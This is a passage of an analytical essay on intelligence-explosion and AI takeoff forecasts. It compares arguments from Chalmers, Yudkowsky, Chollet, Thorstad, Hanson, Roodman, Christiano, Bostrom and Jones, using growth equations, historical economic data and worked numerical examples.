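Chalmers combines the speed explosion with a 10% gain in intelligence at every doubling of speed, so that infinitely many generations fit into four years. A hundredfold gain in intelligence would take 49 generations, and the last would have to design and build its successor in about a fifth of a microsecond. Chalmers accepts that physical laws would stop the process at some point, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near the limit.

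This argument, too, depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers notes that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match our intuitive idea of intelligence.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement an AI gets by reinvesting each improvement in itself. He introduces the question with the analogy of a nuclear reactor, where a neutron can split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces this way. Every chain of fissions dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1.

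On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction at the University of Chicago. A neutron-absorbing rod kept k down. Each time they pulled it out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered a pull of twelve inches and correctly predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier pulls would have expected it to settle again.

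In that final stage, k was 1.0006, and the growth was slow only because some neutrons were delayed. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave a splitting atom at once, but about 0.6% come from the later breakdown of the fragments. Counting only prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until the delayed ones arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

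At that value of k, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,156 generations, whether or not some neutrons are delayed. Delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation, which was about a tenth of a second in Fermi's pile and would have been less than a ten-thousandth of a second with prompt neutrons alone. In a bomb, k may be about 2.3, but growth is still exponential as long as k stays constant.

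Yudkowsky uses the nuclear pile as a simple case before turning to a more complicated one. He says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He then describes three positions on how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself.

If k is below 1, the process fizzles. The argument for this case is that most problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself would then get a return of log(w) units. A million units of work would return about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those would raise the return by only about 0.00001. In Yudkowsky's scenario, people can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve little more than one, so building them is not worth the cost.

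A fizzle can still speed up progress considerably. Suppose human researchers keep supplying improvements, and each improvement leads, on average, to k further ones of the same size. Each human improvement then yields 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, which is two if k is 0.5 and ten if k is 0.9. The feedback loop multiplies human progress by a fixed factor, but it dies out if the researchers stop contributing.

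Yudkowsky uses the term "combustion" for the case where k is slightly above 1. World economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, even though clever people have constantly reinvested their discoveries. On this view, replacing brains with silicon should not change the pattern, and no single AI will matter much compared with an economy of billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes this position, without confirmation, to the economist Robin Hanson. AI would gradually raise the growth rate until the economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year. That would be startlingly fast, but people would have some chance to react. Of the three positions, combustion is the one that starts from past exponential growth, and its holders doubt that there will be a sudden explosion.

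An explosion requires k to be well above 1 on a short timescale. Yudkowsky argues for this partly from human evolution and partly from a difference between people and AI. People gained a great deal from agriculture, science and computers, but could not use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could rewrite its own software or acquire more hardware. These improvements correspond to prompt neutrons because the AI could make them without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time it ran out of quick improvements, it might be clever enough to design new manufacturing technology and build faster processors.

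These positions lie on a spectrum, and Yudkowsky concedes that the step from each argument to its scenario is open to dispute. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance when his pile would sustain a chain reaction, but nobody understands intelligence that well. Yudkowsky therefore hopes at most to estimate roughly whether k is below 1, near 1 or far above 1.

### Chollet's objection from linear progress

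François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that self-improvement does not behave like this. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a reply to the essay, quotes his main claims. He argues that civilisation is already a self-improving system and advances at a roughly linear pace. He also argues that, in practice, bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions limit such systems to linear or S-shaped growth.

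In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, Chollet agrees that self-improvement is real and that people can accelerate any problem-solving process. But he argues that no system exists in isolation, so when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. In science, for example, the number of published papers has grown enormously, but he takes this as a measure of the resources science consumes and thinks progress itself is not exploding.

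Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published a post with a calculation that supports the same conclusion. If machine intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its present level, then after time T it has grown roughly as T × log(T). Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, that is a fifteenfold increase, compared with tenfold for linear growth. The logarithm reflects the diminishing returns that chess programs get from extra computing power. The author finds it very plausible that machine design has similar diminishing returns, but does not claim to know.

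In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky tested Chollet's arguments but did not try to make the whole case for an explosion.

One of those arguments relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Chollet infers that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky responds that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, where a thousand heads in a row reveal nothing about the next toss. In the actual world, some methods work far more widely than others. For example, a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works for coins with that bias, while Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), can be used to estimate the bias of any coin. People can recognise further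 patterns, such as strict alternation, that Laplace's rule does not capture. This seems to me a sufficient answer to the argument from the theorem, though it does not address the bottlenecks.

Chollet also stresses that human intelligence depends on culture, which a lone AI would lack. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the board game Go, whose human masters learn from centuries of recorded play. DeepMind's AlphaGo also began with human games, but less than two years later AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch and far surpassed human players within three days. This shows that an AI can do without inherited knowledge in at least one field. However, Go has fixed rules and a computer can simulate a game almost instantly, while AI researchers have to run experiments that take time and computing power.

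Yudkowsky's 2013 argument for an intelligence explosion contains the best reply to the claim about linear progress. Civilisation has improved its tools and institutions, but the brains that do the research have stayed much the same, so its record cannot show what happens when the researchers themselves improve. This weakens Chollet's inference from history, but it does not remove the bottlenecks, because better AI researchers could still spend most of their time waiting for experiments or chips. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* also disputes the record itself, maintaining that civilisation's progress has already become exponential. That disagreement is hard to settle without an agreed unit of scientific progress.

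### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. The singularity hypothesis also requires growth to stay rapid while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and he thinks its defenders have not justified this. He classes Chalmers's model as exponential and points out that most other defenders expect faster growth. Even sustained exponential growth is a strong assumption, and it may still be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, for example, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years.

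Thorstad begins from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

Research gets harder over time because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, so sustaining Moore's law took far more research. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem rather than from who works on it.

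A single bottleneck can also hold back the whole loop. If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the process becomes at most ten times faster. Hardware is already close to its physical limits, since the smallest transistors are about ten atoms across.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. The transistor comparison also doesn't address Chalmers's thesis, which relates the intelligence of a designer to that of its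 designs. The comparison is stronger evidence against rapid self-improvement by an AI that relies mainly on acquiring hardware.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence is more damaging. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers says that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Turing from an average person, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have created nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. The gap in design ability also may not have been small.

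However, diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out a fast takeoff, because the result depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose again that the first AI generation brings a gain of 10%. If each later gain is 5% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.5%, 9.0% and so on), intelligence levels off at about seven times its starting value. If each is only 2% smaller, it levels off at about 131 times, and a hundredfold gain takes 144 generations, or less than three years at a week each. Thorstad accepts that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. He and Chalmers therefore disagree mainly about how far the loop can run before the gains become too small, and neither has measured it.

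### One growth premise in place of another

The argument does not assume that AI progress has been exponential. Chalmers's premises could all be true if past progress had been linear or irregular, and even perfectly exponential progress in the past would not guarantee that the proportionality thesis is true.

The argument still needs a premise about growth. A constant percentage gain per generation is exponential growth, counted in generations instead of years. A defender of a fast takeoff must also show that generations will be short, and a defender of singular growth must show that their length will shrink towards zero. Thorstad is right that Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. Good gives none, and Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

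The new premise is still an improvement, because it concerns the process that would drive a takeoff. It also gives researchers two specific things to measure: how much better the next AI system becomes when a more capable one helps design it, and how long each round takes. The history of technology contains few such observations, because until recently people did nearly all the designing.

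## Extrapolated trends against causal models

Moore's law, like almost every long trend in technology, reflects the work of human designers. One of Kurzweil's graphs extended the line fitted to past data until a $1,000 computer was as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, and then a billion times. Around 2001, Yudkowsky asked him why Moore's law should keep its pace once machines did the designing. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that chips would become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. He was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

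### The engineers behind the trend

Yudkowsky starts from the cause of Moore's law. Each generation of chips needs more knowledge and better manufacturing than the last, so there must be an underlying curve of difficulty, though nobody can observe it directly. Human engineers moved along this curve by thinking, experimenting and building tools. Their brains ran at the same speed throughout, and Moore's doubling time is how long each step took them. If faster minds take over, each step should take less time and the trend should bend upwards. The doubling time would stay the same only if chips became harder to improve just as AI took over the work, and by exactly enough to cancel the gain in speed. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect such a coincidence.

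Yudkowsky tests the idea on an extreme case. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics seems to allow minds that think a million times as fast as ours. Such a mind would do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds. Yudkowsky uses 18 months as the doubling time in Moore's law, and he asks whether anyone would still expect these minds to need that long for their next generation of hardware. However, the speedup applies only to thinking, and chip designers also wait for factories and test results.

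The number of engineers grew, so the picture of them as unchanging needs correcting. Semiconductor research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and to offset this, companies had to do about 14% more research for each two-year doubling than for the one before.

Suppose that AI makes this workforce ten times as productive overnight and that research effort then stays fixed. The first doubling takes 2.4 months instead of two years, and each later one takes 14% longer than the last. After 17 doublings and about 12 years, the doubling time is back to two years. Under the old trend, there would have been six doublings in those 12 years, and the workforce would have had to keep growing.

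In this example the trend breaks upwards, but growth after the break is slower than exponential because the researchers speed up only once. If they ran on the chips they were improving, each doubling would speed up the next, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky compares his argument to one the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship they called the Phillips curve. Governments seemed able to increase employment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a time when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped restraining inflation in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and adjusted their behaviour. The curve shifted, and by the time Lucas wrote, the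 United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

Lucas concluded that economists cannot predict the effects of a new policy from a pattern they observed under the old one. They have to model things that the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences, available technology and limits on resources. Economists call these microfoundations. The table shows the parallel with AI.

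| | Phillips curve | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pattern | Unemployment is low when inflation is high | Capability doubles at a steady interval |
| Conditions at the time | The central bank restrains inflation | People do the research |
| Behaviour behind the pattern | Employers and workers expect modest inflation | Researchers think at human speed, and their number grows gradually |
| What changes | The central bank accepts more inflation | AI systems do the research |
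| What a causal model has to include | Preferences, technology and resource limits | The researchers' speed and skill, the difficulty of each advance, and the wait for experiments and hardware |

The parallel supports only the conclusion that a doubling time from the era of human research may not last once AI systems do the research, not that progress will speed up, let alone by how much. Predicting a speed-up also requires assuming that AI systems get more research done than the people they replace, that research does not get harder fast enough to cancel the gain, and that experiments and hardware do not prevent the speed-up. A company that replaced good researchers with cheaper, worse AI could slow its progress. The critique also applies to superexponential curves that forecasters fit to past data, and to estimates of the returns to research from a time when all researchers were human.

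A trend can survive a change in its causes. Yudkowsky mentions the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending so that chips improved at the rate the industry expected. In that case, Moore's law was partly a plan. A company whose engineers became ten times as fast might then cut its research budget instead of beating the schedule, at least until a competitor beat it.

In a study inside Anthropic, METR traced most of the recent acceleration to AI. This is early evidence that using AI for research steepens the trend, though people there still did much of the research.

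### The outside view

Experiments on how people make predictions offer serious support for relying on trends. When psychologists ask people when they will finish their Christmas shopping, the answers are far too optimistic. People predict more accurately if they recall when they finished last year. Imagining where, when and how they will shop makes their forecasts more optimistic and less accurate. A project's planners, who know its details, also tend to predict its progress less accurately than experienced outsiders who know only how similar projects went. Psychologists call a forecast based on the details an inside view, and one based on the record of similar cases an outside view.

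Hanson is the main advocate of the outside view in the takeoff debate. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson warned that people forget how quickly errors accumulate when they reason about details. An argument with five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, has only a 33% chance of being entirely right. Hanson also expected people to claim that the next great change would be an exception to the pattern, as investors had said that the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

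Hanson also argued that because new theories and abstractions are very easy to invent, people should test them "near", on things they know well, before applying them "far", to things they know little about. People can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured Yudkowsky's difficulty curve, and assuming a different curve might give a different forecast. By Hanson's rule, a forecaster should rely on transistor counts until the difficulty curve has proved useful on familiar cases.

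*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints one such nearby test, which Hanson proposed in 2008. He imagined a company, UberTool, that used its tools to improve them, kept the improvements to itself and eventually took over most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, although Engelbart never expected to take over the world. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

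Yudkowsky argues that the feedback was too weak, because what Engelbart's team produced did little to increase its own abilities. This fits his view of Moore's law, since a better mouse does not change the engineer's brain. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that better tools alone do not set off an explosion, but it is much weaker evidence about researchers who can improve themselves.

The record of other technologies also favours the outside view. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a sudden advance by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Large jumps are extremely rare by this measure. AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that AI will be more prone to them, though it considers the question open. This is evidence against a sudden jump above the trend line, but it is compatible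 with a trend that gradually gets steeper.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own outside view does not predict that the present exponential will continue. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that a few exponentials, each much steeper than the last, described the record well. He calls them growth modes. The table gives his preferred version, with an earlier mode that tracks the size of the largest animal brains instead of output.

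| Growth mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million years ago | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if there is one | within about a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Industry's late date comes from how Hanson combines the curves. The transition to farming was sharp because farming largely replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, so industry took over gradually, and when he wrote, the world economy was still doubling about every 15 years. Each mode grew between about 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson assumed that the next speedup would be similar in size, which gives the doubling time in the last row.

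Hanson illustrates the result with a new growth mode that becomes noticeable in 2041. Within six years, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. He admits that this sounds fantastic, but a forecast of industrial growth would have sounded just as fantastic to farmers.

He describes a new mode as beginning in a small, fast-growing sector and changing overall growth only when that sector becomes a large part of the economy. He suggests brain emulation as the cause, which would let companies turn computers into skilled workers almost immediately.

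The model has a mixed record. Hanson tested it by predicting twentieth-century growth from only the data up to 1900. A simpler version, which adds four exponentials together, predicted a 35-fold increase in output, close to the actual 37-fold increase. His preferred version predicted a 22-fold increase. That version also implies that the doubling time should by now be falling from 15 years towards 6.3, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

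The forecast for the next mode is also less precise than it looks in the table. The simpler version gives doubling times between about 18 days and four years, depending on which past speedup Hanson uses as a guide. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson wrote of a doubling time "measured in days". All these figures come from three or four past transitions, so they are some evidence that a large speedup is possible, but little evidence of its size.

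### Growth that was already superexponential

The same economic history also fits a single accelerating curve, according to *A note on historical economic growth*, which treats growth modes as the main alternative. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a causal explanation for the acceleration, using population estimates going back a million years. More people have more ideas, and one person's idea can help everyone. For most of history, better ways to grow food increased the population rather than people's incomes, and the larger population had still more ideas. If the growth rate rises in proportion to population, the result is the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted.

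David Roodman extended this work in a 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He used world output instead of population, starting at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and ending at $73.6 trillion in 2019. In his model, random events such as plagues and wars can change the course of growth, and their effects carry forward. In some of his simulated histories the economy takes off by 3000 BC, and in others it still has not by AD 5000. When the simulations start from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a range of 16 years either way.

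Roodman shows that standard economics produces an infinity surprisingly easily, though he does not expect an actual one. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises every input from 2 to 6, so output grows ninefold to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation.

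The economist Robert Solow avoided this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy, so the steady growth in his model is largely assumed. A forecaster who drops that assumption can get superexponential growth from a causal model without extrapolating a curve. But such a model need not explode. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes, output shot up and then collapsed.

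His main model fits the last two centuries less well. Given only the earlier data, it put 1820's output at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. These results suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a real break, as Hanson's growth modes imply. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

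Kremer's explanation suggests this is because richer families now have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to more people with ideas. AI systems that could do research would restore this feedback loop, because companies could use their income to buy computers that run more AI researchers. But this is a causal argument about AI, and the old curve does not show whether or when the loop will return.

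The early data are also very poor. Historians have some ancient censuses, but many of these studies use population figures from McEvedy and Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this work in 2020, doubts that the figures can show whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He thinks growth within each earlier era may have been too irregular to fit either a hyperbola or an exponential. The uncertainty matters because the growth rates depend on so few estimates. If the estimates show output doubling between AD 1 and 1000, but the first figure is off by a factor of two, output could have quadrupled or not grown at all.

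### Choosing a reference class

To take an outside view, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new one belongs. Yudkowsky objects that everyone seems to choose a different one. Kurzweil used Moore's law, while Hanson used the transitions to farming and industry. A participant in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of 0%. A forecaster who uses Roodman's data also has to choose between the past fifty years and the past twelve thousand.

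The experiments support the outside view for Christmas shopping, where this year is much like last year, and for software projects that resemble earlier ones. The outside view should work less well when the new case differs from the old cases more than the old cases differ from one another. The experiments also do not settle which reference class to use, and Yudkowsky takes disagreement over the "obvious" one as a sign that forecasters are extrapolating too far.

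Yudkowsky also thinks Hanson's forecasts claim too much precision, and that focusing on brain emulation leaves out the most important possibilities. The economy in Hanson's model gains more copies of human minds, whereas Yudkowsky expects larger gains from minds that are faster, larger or better designed. Hanson replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's draft that every useful model leaves out important factors, and that leaving one out does not mean he considers it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but argued that Hanson's omissions all make the forecast too low.

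Hanson's better answer is his rule that we should test ideas on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Faster or better-designed minds might matter a great deal, but nobody had measured how much, whereas we are familiar with human minds and the growth modes are based on data. This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of an explosion, but a weaker reason to expect the old growth rate to continue, which Hanson himself does not expect.

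Causal models have a similar problem, since two people can find different causes equally obvious. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that much can go wrong when a key quantity is hard to observe. He still prefers causal models because people can check a proposed cause against other evidence.

That evidence includes several kinds of growth besides the linear gains in chess. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but science may not be changing the world any faster. Book production in Europe grew superexponentially after the invention of the printing press. A forecaster who picks one of these as the reference class must ignore the others, whereas a good causal model should explain why they differ. Nobody had built such a model when Yudkowsky wrote, so his argument is a better reason to doubt the old exponential than to trust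 any particular replacement.

### Superexponential but gradual

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that growth accelerates over the long run but still expects a gradual takeoff. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the start of the Christian era took about 1,000 years, the next 600, then 200, 100 and 40. By 1975 a doubling took 15 years, though later ones have taken 20 or more. Christiano thinks acceleration will probably resume, and he sketches future doubling times of 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years. He has little idea whether this will begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

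A reader objected that growth had fallen from about 6% a year to 3.5% over three doublings of the world economy since 1965, apparently for the first time in history. Christiano considers his extrapolation speculative, but no more so than extending forty years of slow growth indefinitely.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* summarises an economic test of takeoff speed that Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output finishes doubling over a four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. Even hyperbolic growth counts as slow by this test, because output doubles between eight and four years before the formula reaches infinity, and the first one-year doubling begins only two years before that date.

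Christiano argues for a slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and almost as useful, so it arrives first. Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception he knows of. Before an AI system can improve itself very quickly, other systems will be able to do so more slowly, and they will already have changed the economy. The feedback loop of self-improvement would then build up across many companies instead of starting suddenly inside one.

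Hanson's history offers some support for a widely shared takeoff. In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that the pioneers of farming and industry were less dominant than those of earlier innovations, mainly because knowledge leaked to competitors more easily. Leading AI companies could reverse this trend if they kept their best systems secret.

The main disagreement is whether a slightly weaker AI is only slightly less useful. If AI research depends on an ability that systems either have or lack, systems just below that threshold might have little effect. Christiano considers the gap between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for this possibility, though he finds the comparison weak.

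A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could still take only a few years, and so may count as fast by other definitions. World output is also an indirect measure of AI capability. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI progress may not show up in output until very late, and a reply there gives a simple example. Suppose AI can do any human job, AI output triples every year, and human output stays the same. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. Over the four years before that, the economy grows by 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%. It almost doubles over that period, and a little ordinary growth in human output would be enough to meet Christiano's test. Yet the first clearly unusual year, with growth of 7%, ends only two years before the first one-year doubling begins.

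## When self-improvement outruns an exponential

Kremer's model of population growth and most models of self-improving AI rest on the same equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

For AI, A is capability and k sets the pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the current level of A affects how fast A rises. If p is 0, the current level has no effect and growth is linear. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed at which it rises, so growth is exponential. In Kremer's model, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to population, so p is 2.

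### One exponent, three kinds of growth

The value of p determines how each doubling time compares with the last. Going from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of going from 1 to 2, but at 2^p times the speed. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule to a loop whose first doubling takes 12 months.

| p | First five doublings, in months | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
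|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

With p at 0.8, growth never stops, but it follows the fifth power of time and falls further and further behind the exponential. With p at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

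12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + … = 12 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)) ≈ 93 months

Capability passes a million times its starting value after 87 months and becomes infinite six months later. For any p above 1, the curve is A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t\*)^(1/(p−1)), where t\* is the time at which capability becomes infinite. Only p = 2 gives a hyperbola in the strict sense, though many writers call all of these curves hyperbolic. In the AI 2027 superexponential, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, which corresponds to a p of about 1.15.

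In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) was surprised to find that any exponent p above 1 produces an infinity, which comes later the closer p is to 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the infinity comes after two years for p = 2 and after about 145 years for p = 1.01. In the second case, the doubling time takes 100 doublings to halve, so nobody could tell the early part of the curve from an exponential.

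Ord notes that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" solution because it requires p to be exactly 1. A forecaster who expects a self-improving system to grow exponentially therefore needs to justify that value, just as one who expects an explosion needs to justify a higher one.

### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the feedback loop in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with two quantities. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort:

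rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, labels this equation true by definition. We can't use it to make predictions until we specify how the two quantities change. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* covers the main cases for a system that does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. The table compares these with the same cases for an outside team of constant size.

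| Recalcitrance | Outside team does the work | System does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | slower than linear (p = −1) | linear (p = 0) |
| Constant | linear (p = 0) | exponential (p = 1) |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | exponential (p = 1) | hyperbolic (p = 2) |

In every row, handing the work to the system raises p by exactly 1. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is then just exponential. It becomes hyperbolic only if each improvement makes the next one easier.

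Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance is Moore's law. If a team of fixed size doubles chip performance at steady intervals, each doubling adds twice as much as the last for the same work. Hoffman replies that the industry kept putting more resources into chips, so the evidence for falling recalcitrance is far from clear.

Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which most of the system's improvement comes from its own work rather than from an outside team. A product can help its makers for a long time without getting near this point. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

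Bostrom expects optimization power to rise sharply after the crossover, and recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. He concludes that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take either minutes to days or months to years, though he does not rule out decades. One objection in the comments on the guide is that he never quantifies where the crossover lies or how much optimization power will grow. Another is that some of his easy improvements, such as letting the AI read the whole internet, would probably be used up before AI reached human level. This happened with language models, which companies trained on much of the internet long before the models could do research.

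In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) argues that recalcitrance would rise with intelligence because a system would find the easy improvements first. If optimization power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, their ratio approaches a constant, so growth becomes linear.

Benthall supports this with an analysis of prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. An agent that predicts by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. Or it can collect better data, but it depends on the outside world for that.

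This is a good argument that a program cannot improve without limit by rewriting itself on one computer. But the limits could be far above human level, and a company can give its AI more data and hardware. Benthall accepts that the argument is not decisive.

### Jones's growth model, applied to AI

Recalcitrance has no unit, so nobody can measure it directly. Several recent models of AI research replace it with two quantities from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

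dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 24%.

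With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to an exponentially growing population.

To apply the model to AI, let A be the computational efficiency of AI software. If AI systems can do research as well as people, twice the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The workforce L is then C × A, where C is the computing power they run on. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

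dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, everything in front of A is constant and p = 1 + λ − β, so automation has raised the exponent by λ. A one-time improvement in human researchers' tools would only raise the constant δ, which makes growth faster without changing the kind of curve. So in this model, AI changes the shape of growth only because progress in AI keeps enlarging the research workforce.

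Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To see why r has this meaning, suppose the number of researchers grows steadily, so that cumulative effort eventually doubles as often as their number. Each doubling of their number multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. The two effects cancel, and growth is steady, when efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort.

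In the feedback loop, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If doubling the workforce then more than doubles efficiency, the loop accelerates. The table shows invented values, where the first doubling again takes 12 months.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | each doubling takes longer |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | exponential |
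| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | infinite after 179 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | infinite after 93 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | infinite after 179 months |

The last two rows have the same r but very different dates. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how strongly.

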